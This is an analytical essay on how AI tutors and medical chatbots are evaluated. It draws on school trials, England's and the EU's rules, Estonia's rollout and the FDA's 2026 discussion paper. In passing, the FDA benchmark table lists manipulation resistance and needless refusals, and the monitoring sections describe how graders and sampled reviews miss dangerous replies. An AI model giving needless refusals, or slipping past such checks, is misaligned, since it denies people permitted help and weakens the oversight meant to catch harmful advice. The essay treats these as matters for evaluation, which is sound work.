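GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. A school that judged the two tutors only by practice scores would have accepted both.

The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most or all of the harm but did not produce a gain. Describing the result as "no difference" overstates its precision. GPT Tutor would have narrowly passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 points and failed one with a margin of 2. Because the researchers assigned whole classes to each tutor, precision depends heavily on the number of classes. Halving the width of the interval would take about 200 classes instead of 50.

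GPT Base also made many mistakes, answering correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Yet pupils' exam results were not reliably worse on the kinds of problem where its reasoning was often faulty, although there was weak evidence that its arithmetic errors did some harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils did worse mainly because they used the chatbot as a crutch. If they are right, more accurate models will not solve the problem. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which gives pupils even less reason to work through a problem before copying the answer.

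Pupils who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam when they had not. Satisfaction surveys therefore cannot replace an exam.

The experiment took place in one school, and pupils took the exam in the same session as the practice, so it provides little evidence of what they remembered a month later. Practice scores also counted towards pupils' grades, which may have made them more likely to copy answers, though marked homework creates the same incentive.

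### A later test without help

The main endpoint for an AI tutor should be pupils' scores on a later test taken without the tutor, compared with those of similar pupils who did not have it.

The test needs supervision. Pupils can now use a chatbot for almost any work they do alone, so a quiz taken at home may measure the chatbot's ability more than the pupil's. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) studied 3.2 million learning interactions over ten years on ALEKS, an online maths programme. It compared word problems, which a pupil can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school pupils spent on the word problems fell by 31.3%. It fell by 9.0% among middle-school pupils and did not detectably change in grade 5.

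The same finding complicates the comparison group. In Turkey, a teacher and another member of staff made sure that pupils with laptops used no other websites. In an ordinary school, many pupils without the tutor will be using ChatGPT at home. These pupils are a fair comparison group for a school deciding whether to buy a tutor, but the tutor could then look good only because it does less harm than ChatGPT, so a trial should record what the comparison group uses.

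The delay before the test also matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without ordinary generative AI. They then took tests without help, immediately and a week later. Access to AI raised their scores on the first test, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

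This result is more encouraging than the Turkish one, and it is evidence against assuming that a general assistant always harms learning. But the participants were undergraduates, who may be better than 14-year-olds at resisting the temptation to ask for the answer. The experiment assigned access to AI but apparently let students decide how to use it, so those who used it as a tutor may already have been keener to learn. The researchers would have missed the fading if they had tested only on the first day. Another recent study, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), reports that people who had AI help gave up more easily and did worse on their own.

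The test should also include problems that differ from the practice material, since a pupil can pass a near-copy by remembering the steps. It should count every pupil who was offered the tutor, because a product that drives away the weakest half of the class may get an excellent score if only the pupils who keep using it are counted. In Turkey, five class sessions did not go as assigned, for instance because laptops arrived late, but the researchers still counted those pupils in their original groups. Results for weaker pupils should also be reported separately. Both Turkish chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but the gap in the exam did not shrink significantly.

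### A tutor with a teacher reading every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, describes a seven-week trial in May and June 2025 that measured performance on new topics. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi's maths website in class at five UK secondary schools. When they answered the first question of a unit wrongly, 91 pupils got a prewritten hint and the other 74 got a chat with a tutor. For each chat, the website randomly assigned either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching.

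One of 17 experienced teachers approved, edited or replaced each message LearnLM drafted before it reached a pupil. The teacher had to be willing to send the message as their own. Teachers approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji.

| Pupils who answered correctly | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
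|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the closest to a test of learning, because pupils answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. Pupils with LearnLM scored 5.5 percentage points higher than those with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the true difference could be zero or slightly negative, although the paper calls it a clear advantage. The data do support the more modest claim of non-inferiority. With a margin of 5 points, supervised LearnLM would have passed against a qualified teacher, which is a demanding comparator.

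The delay was short, and the design could not measure effects that build up over months, because the same pupil might have LearnLM in one chat and a human in the next. The teachers also said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. They may have used these in their own chats, which would make the two kinds of tutoring look more alike. The team recommends that future trials give each pupil one kind of support for several months and use outside exams.

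All of these learning results come from LearnLM and a teacher working together. The only evidence about LearnLM alone comes from its drafts, and it is mixed. Teachers substantially changed nearly one draft in four. If a chat had five drafts, each with the same independent chance of approval, only about a quarter of chats (0.764⁵ ≈ 26%) would have had no substantial changes.

Most of these changes concerned pace or tone rather than facts. About 44% of them, or about one draft in nine, adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had understood or lost patience. Another 20% or so changed the tone. Without supervision, LearnLM would have sent all of these drafts unedited, and nobody knows how many pupils would have stopped reading. The effect on learning could be small, since a pupil can tolerate an extra question, but the trial gives no way to estimate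 it.

The safety figures have similar limits. The team reports five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts, and no harmful content. But it appears to have looked for errors among the drafts that teachers had changed, so the count would leave out any mistake that a teacher overlooked and approved. With at most 74 pupils, finding no harmful drafts rules out only rates above about 4% per pupil. The pupils were also in class, working on set maths questions for which LearnLM had the correct explanation. A pupil alone with an AI tutor at night might raise different subjects.

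Researchers could test the unsupervised version directly. In a randomly chosen half of the chats, teachers would still read every draft but step in only to prevent harm. Pupils' results on the later test would then show whether the teachers' changes to pace and tone had helped them learn.

### England's product standards

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets detailed safety standards for generative AI products in England. It applies mainly to companies that supply schools and colleges. The version of 19 January 2026 added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. In a speech announcing that version, the education secretary cited high-profile cases that pointed to a possible link between conversational AI and self-harm.

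Some of the expectations are specific enough to test as they stand. Others need a number or a definition first.

| Area | A tester could check this now | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The same filters work on a pupil's own phone | How much harmful content may get through |
| Monitoring | The school must confirm its safeguarding contact before the product starts | How quickly an urgent alert must arrive |
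| Cognitive development | The product does not give full solutions by default | What counts as a "genuine" attempt, and how much reliance on the product is too much |
| Emotional and social development | Pupils cannot bypass the time limit | How long the limit should be |
| Mental health | Replies to a distressed pupil always point to human help | How many distressed pupils the product may miss |
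| Manipulation | The product does not mix advertising with teaching | Where encouragement becomes flattery |

The department expects products to block harmful content "effectively and reliably", which suppliers can interpret differently. Testing must be "sufficient", including for new versions of the model, but the department does not say how many pupils or conversations that requires. By comparison, the FDA's advisers on therapy chatbots asked for large trials before minors use them.

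The section on cognitive development fits the Turkish results well. Products should begin with hints, ask pupils to attempt a step, and show a full solution only after a real attempt, much as GPT Tutor did. They should also detect when pupils avoid doing the thinking themselves, for example by pasting in an answer, and report how often this happens. A tester could send a product 500 requests for the answer, in the words pupils use, and count how often it provides the answer.

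A product can follow this design and still teach badly. Pupils who used GPT Tutor learned no more than pupils who used books, and teachers in the LearnLM trial often had to cut short the kind of questioning the department wants. The standards expect suppliers to support their claims with robust evidence and to publish a plan with "outcome measures" for children's development. But they do not require a test that pupils take without the product, or set a result that products must achieve. The department calls its list a minimum that may change as research appears, and adding such a test would be sensible.

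It is also still unsettled what the standards mean in practice. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to submit imagined examples of how the standards would look in real products, for a guide the university is preparing with the department. When the update appeared, Davies (2026) suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools in schools did not yet comply.

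The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service, rates how convincingly a study shows that a school programme caused an improvement. It reserves its top rating for strong designs, such as randomized trials that lose few participants. An AI tutor could have a highly rated trial and still flatter pupils or ignore a mention of suicide. England's standards cover those dangers but don't establish whether pupils learn, so a school needs both kinds of evidence for the version it is buying.

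### Why EU law mostly leaves tutoring out

The EU's AI Act treats four uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what pupils have learned, judging which level of education suits them, and watching for cheating during tests. Ordinary tutoring is not one of them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, state that tutoring systems that give pupils personal feedback should not count as high-risk. They also exclude systems that pupils choose to use on their own, unless the use leads to a recognized qualification.

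An AI tutor can become high-risk because of how a school uses its output. The European Commission gives the example of a learning assistant that writes a report with grades after each unit. If the teacher uses those reports in deciding final grades, the assistant is high-risk, even though its main purpose is to help pupils improve.

The boundary is less clear for a tutor that selects what a pupil studies next. The draft excludes software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises but includes systems that determine whether a pupil moves up to a higher-level course. A tutor that keeps a pupil on easy material for a year could have much the same effect as a placement decision, even though no one made such a decision.

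Singling out grades and admissions makes sense, since a mistake there can close off a career and the pupil may never learn why. But the harm in the Turkish experiment came from ordinary help with practice. Under the draft, the provider of a tutor like GPT Base would have no duty to test it against thresholds set in advance, however many pupils used it.

National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, so they will not apply to education until 2 December 2027. The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

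### Estonia's national rollout

Estonia started its AI Leap programme without waiting for these rules. The education ministry, the president's advisers and technology entrepreneurs set up the programme together. It offers pupils a learning app that uses ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for education. The ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted it for Estonian schools, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. The programme's head, Ivo Visak, compared the rollout to "building a plane while it's flying".

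AI Leap's chief operations officer told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme is voluntary for schools but reached 99% of upper secondary schools and 20,000 pupils in its first year (Irish Examiner, *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*). About 900 pupils tried the app in late 2025, and all pupils in the programme could use it from the end of January 2026. Apolitical reports that 7,700 had activated accounts by March and just under half of those used the app each week. Weekly users were therefore fewer than one in five of the 20,000 pupils.

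AI Leap has published more than many companies do, including an independent risk analysis by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics that covers teaching practices, relationships and data as well as the software. But Estonia does not appear to have published a learning result that the app had to achieve before release, or one that would lead to its withdrawal. The effect on learning was still unknown when Apolitical wrote its account, with findings due later in 2026.

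An OpenAI report on education, summarized by the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, published some first-year survey results in November (PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026)). Of the 828 teachers who responded, 794 had used AI in their work, and the 723 who estimated their time savings reported an average of 1.8 hours a week. The 182 pupils who responded gave their app an average rating of 3.07 out of 5, and far more of them would discourage others from using it than would recommend it.

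Those ratings are poor evidence in either direction. An app that withholds answers may annoy pupils because it makes them think, and the Turkish pupils were happy with a chatbot that had set back their learning. According to PyTorchKR, OpenAI's own report also says that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. It recommends that governments commission independent evaluations that the supplier cannot refuse. This is good advice, and more notable because it comes from the supplier. The report itself contained no measured learning outcomes.

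The app reached nearly every school so quickly that few remain for comparison, which makes its effect harder to measure. Comparing frequent and infrequent users would be misleading, since the two groups probably differ in other ways. The same problem arises in the OECD's international PISA tests, where pupils who said they used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science. The OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher, warned that this does not show that chatbots caused the gap. Weaker pupils may ask for more help.

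Each expansion is another chance to create a comparison group, for example by drawing lots to decide which schools get the app a term earlier. AI Leap is already expanding in general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year, according to Eurydice, the EU's network on education systems. AI Leap's chief operations officer told the Irish committee that primary schools would have to wait for an impact study, because the programme did not expect children of that age to have the necessary critical thinking skills yet. The programme would still have to decide, before seeing the study, how much pupils must learn for the expansion to primary schools to go ahead.

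## The FDA's 2026 proposal to test AI the way clinicians are tested

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on how it might judge medical devices built on generative AI. Doctors sit exams, practise under supervision and face later checks, without being tested on every possible patient. The FDA's central question is whether AI devices could qualify in a similar way.

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force, and the FDA's web page for it describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. It does not set out what evidence future applications will need, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Formal policy may be years away. The FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance followed years later, according to Covington's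 *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. It accepted the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them. The ideas in the new paper could also affect applications before any rule exists.

### Two scales of risk

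The FDA would rate each device function on two scales, one for how independently it acts and one for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four levels of independence. A function may give information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease. It may direct action, for example by strongly recommending emergency care. It may also act under a clinician's supervision or act alone. Utah's prescription agent would become more independent on this scale, without any change to its software, as physicians go from approving every renewal to checking a sample.

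Risk also depends on severity, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care, or on how to adjust insulin, ranks high. An agent that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both act alone.

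Under the FDA's proposal, adding "talk to your doctor" to a piece of advice does not make it less directive. Because a chat can start with what a drug does and end with whether to skip tonight's dose, the agency is considering assessing risk over realistic whole conversations. It is also considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for clinicians, because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer.

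In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to any presumption that patient-facing products are riskier. It contrasts a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine now. The contrast is sound for products that do only one of these things, but a general conversational agent can do both within a few minutes, and its developer would have to show that it doesn't do both.

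Developers cannot yet tell from the grid what the FDA would require of them. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny each region would bring, how the regions relate to the existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices, or which functions count as devices. The Chamber supports the two scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples, since manufacturers may otherwise describe similar products differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around them instead of the risks. That fear seems realistic, because Innolitics, which sells help with FDA applications, already advises developers to choose "the lightest clinical confirmation approach the risk placement supports".

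### Ten elements to benchmark

The device would then go through benchmarking, which means large-scale testing without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements from the paper:

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger and escalating | How long it takes to escalate as a conversation develops; false reassurance; too little or too much escalation |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to gradual drift; needless refusals |
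| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information; handing over to a clinician when necessary |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, reasons not to give a treatment, special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function; unit conversions; implausible values |
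| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the user, encouragement of blind trust |
| Generalizability | Robustness | The same result after repetition, rewording, reordering or a long conversation |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Acting through other software | Safe planning; noticing a tool's errors; asking a human before an irreversible step |

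Not every element would apply to every device; an app that never uses other software could skip the last one. The list covers much more than a medical exam does, and a device could fail some elements by being too cautious as well as by not being cautious enough. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would do badly on escalation, and one that refused every awkward question would do badly on scope.

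The FDA would test the finished product, not the underlying model alone. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that instructions, document retrieval, guardrails and the user interface can all change how a device performs. The Turkish school experiment illustrates this outside medicine, since both tutors ran on GPT-4 but only one lowered pupils' exam scores. A company that builds a symptom checker on someone else's model therefore could not rely on the supplier's benchmark results.

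Test methods and acceptance criteria would be fixed beforehand, and graders would be independent of both the applicant and the model's developer. The FDA also recognizes that a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions in training, that scores may have reached the ceiling, and that the cases may not resemble real patients. As one possible remedy, it suggests that qualified outside organizations could keep secret test sets, much as exam boards do.

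A language model could serve as a grader if it met the same expectation of independence. Innolitics welcomes this and has proposed checking such graders against acceptance rates above 95%. That may not be strict enough for rare failures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are dangerous, and the grader correctly classifies 95% of the dangerous replies and 95% of the safe ones. It flags 95 dangerous replies and 495 safe ones, so the failure rate appears to be 5.9% when it is 1%. Clinicians can identify the false alarms by rereading the 590 flagged replies, but they would still miss the five dangerous replies among the 9,410 that the grader passed.

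### Five forms of clinical confirmation

A device that did well would go on to clinical confirmation, in conditions closer to real use. Applied to a clinic's night-time symptom chatbot, the five forms in the paper would look like this:

- Retrospective evaluation: the developer runs the chatbot on messages that real patients sent in the past, with synthetic cases added where data are scarce.
- Shadow deployment: the chatbot works unseen on tonight's cases.
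- Standardized patients: trained actors describe symptoms to the chatbot, each following the same brief.
- Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge the chatbot's handling of real cases, sometimes without knowing whether a person or a machine gave the advice.
- Prospective study: patients use the chatbot under a research protocol, perhaps in a randomized trial.

Innolitics orders these methods by increasing rigour and patient exposure. For a conversational agent, the order is less clear, because a session with an actor may reveal more about history-taking than a shadow deployment does. A developer who uses only one method could miss the failure that matters most for the product.

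The FDA says a prospective study "might not" be necessary in every case. It asks how developers should justify their choice of study design and how many cases they would need. Choosing a sample size is difficult because some of these designs do not measure a traditional outcome such as recovery, and any limit on dangerous advice is still subject to the rule of three.

### Which clinician should a chatbot match?

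A test of open-ended replies also needs a comparator. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possible comparators from the paper: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and "a median clinician in practice". The FDA adds that someone would have to choose between generalists and specialists.

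An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. A chatbot decides whether patients need emergency care, and investigators later work out the right answer from what happened to each patient. The chatbot is right 90% of the time and the median general practitioner 85% of the time. If five such practitioners vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

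0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² ≈ 97.3%

Suppose the chatbot and each comparator judge separate sets of 1,000 cases. The chatbot passes if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above −5 points.

| Comparator | Right answers | Chatbot's difference in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients deciding alone | 60% | +30 (+26.4 to +33.6) | Passes |
| Median general practitioner | 85% | +5 (+2.1 to +7.9) | Passes |
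| Median emergency specialist | 93% | −3 (−5.4 to −0.6) | Fails |
| Majority of five general practitioners | 97.3% | −7.3 (−9.4 to −5.2) | Fails |

The same chatbot is better than an ordinary doctor and clearly worse than five of them voting together. A real panel would gain less from voting, because doctors with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Even so, a company would much rather be compared with the median practitioner, so the regulator should choose the comparison before the test.

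The median is the fairer comparator for a service that stands in for a single doctor, because patients who need help in the middle of the night can't consult five. To measure performance "in practice", the test should copy the conditions under which people get care, since a doctor with a full waiting room will do worse than one who reads tidy cases in a quiet office.

A panel is more useful as the reference standard, as it was for the retinal photographs in the IDx-DR trial, than as the comparator. If the panel's consensus is both the answer key and the performance to beat, no chatbot can outscore the panel, and a chatbot that is right where the panel is wrong is marked wrong. A blind comparison, in which the panel grades both the chatbot and a sample of ordinary clinicians, is better.

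Where a clinician reads the output before acting, the FDA suggests measuring the clinician and device together. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA also asks whether some devices should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a delayed appointment or nothing at all. Utah's AI office and its medical board disagreed on this question. This comparison favours the chatbot most, as the first row shows, and it is fair only if the chatbot's users really would have had nobody to ask.

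### Does the analogy with doctors hold?

According to Innolitics, the FDA cites three articles for the idea of judging AI the way medicine judges clinicians: Freyer and colleagues in Nature Medicine in 2025, Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum in 2026, and a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in JAMA, also in 2026. Eglovitch quotes the agency's summary of two recent studies, which found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules and proposed a system modelled on medical training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues.

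Reduced to its premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can test a doctor, or a chatbot, on every case that will come up.
2. A good exam on a sample of cases predicts performance on the rest.
3. Supervised practice exposes faults that the exam missed, while someone can still correct them.
4. Later checks catch any decline.
5. A chatbot that passes through the same stages therefore deserves similar trust within its intended use.

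The claim about exams is the weakest. An exam can be short because human abilities go together. A doctor who can adjust a dose for failing kidneys has almost certainly also learned to notice that the patient is a child. Doctors also train similarly and fail in familiar ways, through tiredness, haste or an unfamiliar disease, and medicine has had generations to build exams and working habits around those failures. A language model may adjust the dose correctly but fail to notice that the patient is a child. In the Oxford trial, the models' exam scores also poorly predicted how well people did when they used the models.

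One natural reply is that nobody trusts doctors on the strength of an exam either. New doctors spend years treating patients under supervision, and that experience is the main reason people trust them. This is a good reply, because supervised practice samples the actual work and does not assume that having one ability implies having others. If a chatbot has strange gaps in its abilities, a supervisor who watches enough conversations will find the more common ones.

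But the FDA's version would not guarantee any supervised practice, although lawyers at Crowell & Moring liken clinical confirmation to it. A chatbot is not treating anyone when it works through old messages, talks to actors or runs unseen in the background. Of the five forms of clinical confirmation, only a prospective study with clinicians present closely resembles a residency, and the FDA suggests that some devices could do without such a study.

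Supervised experience also goes out of date faster for software than for doctors, because a company can replace the model behind its chatbot overnight. Any blind spot in the new model then appears in every copy at once, whereas a poor doctor harms only his or her own patients and has colleagues who may notice.

In some ways, chatbots are easier to test and control than clinicians. A developer can put a chatbot through 10,000 simulated consultations before each release, repeat the ones it failed and withdraw it everywhere within minutes, which no medical school can do with a graduate. Regulators could therefore require far more evidence about a chatbot than about a young doctor, at little extra cost.

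The Chamber of Commerce dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability. It would rather have developers name the tasks a device must perform and show where it is reliable and where it isn't. This is the more cautious position, because a medical licence covers a wide range of work and the evidence for a chatbot rarely extends beyond the tasks in the test.

Some doctors reject the idea of licensing AI. A resolution the American Medical Association received in March (AMA, 2026) called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The FDA's idea is more modest, since it would still authorize a product for a stated use.

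### Less proof before release, more checking after

In what may be the paper's most contested sentence, the FDA considers accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. To monitor a product, the company could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any important change, independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and software could check for drift, a gradual loss of performance as patients, data or models change.

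Innolitics argues for the trade. A study before release measures one version in one population, often months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring covers the product people are using and can find failures nobody thought to test for. Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty*, similarly observes that AI devices often perform well in testing but less reliably on real patients whose data differ from the development data. Innolitics has lobbied for this trade since 2024 and sells the engineering it would require, but the argument does not depend on its motives, because no study before launch can detect what a model update will do a year later.

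One argument against accepting more uncertainty is that many devices already need little evidence, so the change would lower the standard further. *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (epocrates, 2026) summarizes research on almost 1,400 authorized AI devices, nearly all of which had been validated only on accuracy or other substitutes for patient benefit.

Monitoring also finds severe failures only after they have happened, and often long after. If clinicians review a random 1% of conversations, the first severe failure they see will on average be the hundredth to occur. If they review 5%, it will be the twentieth. Rarer failures take longer to find, but the average number that occur before one is found stays the same. Complaints may reveal a failure sooner, but a patient who was wrongly told to stay at home may not know that the advice was wrong, or may have died. A supervising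 program could read every conversation, but, as the FDA acknowledges, someone would have to evaluate that program too.

Replacing some pre-release evidence with monitoring seems reasonable for errors that are frequent, mild and reversible. A chatbot that explains eczema cream too technically, for example, does limited harm before reviewers notice. For dangerous advice, monitoring should only add to the pre-release evidence. The FDA could use the two risk scales to make this distinction if it decides what each region of the grid requires.

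Another obstacle is legal authority. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the proposed monitoring may need new authority, whereas the tests before release appear to fit existing processes. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence before release and then found that it could not enforce the monitoring, patients would face the uncertainty without the protection that monitoring was meant to provide. Lenz adds that the agency's guidance has long allowed data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice.

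Device makers may also lack the information they need for monitoring, because a supplier can update a model without telling them. The FDA therefore proposes voluntary, confidential files in which suppliers would describe their models and commit to giving notice of updates, though it concedes that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". Device makers can partly protect themselves by rerunning a fixed test every night, as Innolitics has proposed, and by negotiating the right to keep using an old version of the model.

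An FDA pilot called TEMPO already tests a form of the trade. MedTech Dive reports that participating companies collect data from real use without first getting the usual authorization. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy in phone calls with an AI voice agent. According to Innolitics, Limbic's licensed clinicians supervise every patient and review sessions and outcomes. This arrangement is closer to a residency than most of the FDA's forms of clinical confirmation are, although the supervisors work for the company whose product they supervise.

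### More than 500 comments

The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, which gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber of Commerce wants evaluation standards written with industry and standards bodies, requirements that rise smoothly with risk, and no automatic link between a place on the grid and a route to market. The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

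A second dispute is over who should be responsible for safety and performance. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive much the same in September, but said that in her experience vendors do not always keep their products working well. Giving developers this responsibility makes sense as long as someone else sees the raw results, because a company that both runs the monitoring and reports on it has little reason to look hard for its own failures.

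Like the advisers' demands on therapy apps, the proposal may not cover the products most people use. Commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority, though Owens called them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

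Lenz's main criticism concerns design inputs, the written requirements that state what a device must do. Acceptance criteria are supposed to follow from these requirements. The FDA wants the criteria fixed in advance but does not discuss how a developer should write the requirements for a product whose replies vary and whose parts keep changing. Lenz says that discussion arguably should have come before the one about risk and testing.

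For example, the benchmark for recognizing danger would measure how long a chatbot takes to escalate as symptoms emerge, but that time can't be judged a pass or a failure until someone sets a limit. One developer could require its chatbot to recommend an ambulance by the second message that suggests a stroke, while another could allow until the sixth. Both chatbots could pass, even though both developers had set their limits before the test.

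## What the cases share, and a worked set of criteria

The table sets the eight cases side by side. A dash marks a part of the criterion that does not appear to be public.

| Case and role | Who set the criterion | Endpoint | Threshold | Comparator | Population | Environment | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, eye screening | Company, with FDA input | Sensitivity and specificity | Lower bounds above 75% and 77.5% | Fixed numbers | 900 adults with diabetes | Ten primary care sites | Trial fails |
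| Glucose monitors | FDA, by regulation | Closeness to the laboratory value | 70% to 99%, by range; no reversed readings | Fixed numbers | Adults wearing the sensor | Study with blood tests | Does not meet the rule |
| UpDoc, insulin instructions | Company, accepted by FDA | Software tests of later changes | 100% passed | Known right answers | — | Automated tests | Change falls outside the plan |
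| Doctronic, prescription renewals | Company, accepted by Utah | Agreement with physicians | — | Company's physicians | Utah patients | Live service; physicians approve each renewal | State may end the pilot |
| Therabot, therapy | Researchers | Change in symptoms | — | Waiting list | 210 adults | Staff read every message | — |
| ChatGPT Health, urgency advice | — | Right urgency (outside test) | — | — | 60 written cases (outside test) | Single prompts (outside test) | — |
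| ChatGPT, users in crisis | OpenAI | Replies within its policy | — | Earlier models | Difficult conversations | Includes simulated users | — |
| School tutors in England | Department for Education | Product behaviour | — | — | — | — | — |

Three of the eight cases have a numerical threshold, and in all three the output has a right answer that a tester can measure or look up: the grade of a retina, a glucose reading or a computed dose. Agents that question patients can have numerical thresholds too. Those in Utah's newer psychiatric and acne pilots must meet set percentages, and their conversations end in a decision about a prescription, which a physician can mark as right or wrong. Doctronic's agent makes the same kind of decision but has no numerical threshold, so a narrow output makes such a threshold possible but doesn't guarantee one.

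Eight chosen cases can't establish the cause. The three products with numbers are also the only three that went through FDA review, so having an outside reviewer may explain the numbers as much as the narrow output does.

Few of the criteria specify what happens after a failure. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) calls each of its agreements "a controlled test", but no particular result would end the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end it at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic misses an obligation, the office may ask for a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the company cannot produce an adequate one.

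Doctronic's agent and Therabot both talked with real patients while staff checked the results as they came in. No row contains a fixed numerical threshold that an unsupervised conversational agent has met with real users.

### An illustration: advice on how urgently to seek care

The criteria below are an illustration. No regulator uses them, and other people could reasonably choose different numbers.

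Suppose a regional health service runs a nurse telephone line and wants to add an assistant that answers by text. Its intended use is to tell registered adults who write in English about a new symptom which of four levels of care to seek: emergency care now, a clinician within a day, a routine appointment, or self-care. The assistant does not diagnose, prescribe or change treatments. The service excludes children, pregnant patients and people whose main concern is their mental health. If one of them writes anyway, the assistant must hand the conversation to a nurse or a crisis counsellor.

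| Part | Requirement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Main endpoint | Right decisions by users at most 5 points below the nurse line | 800 users per group |
| Severe failures | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | At most 4 in 9,150 |
| Emergencies | More than 90% of them sent to emergency care | About 240 emergencies |
| Subgroups | More than 75% right decisions in each of five groups | About 220 users per group |
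| Outside the role | No dangerous answers | 600 varied conversations |

The main endpoint measures users' decisions because people often fail to act on good advice. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* also requires both accurate advice and better decisions. After each conversation, the service asks what the user intends to do. A week later, three clinicians read the record and decide by majority which level of care was right. They do not know whether a nurse or the assistant gave the advice.

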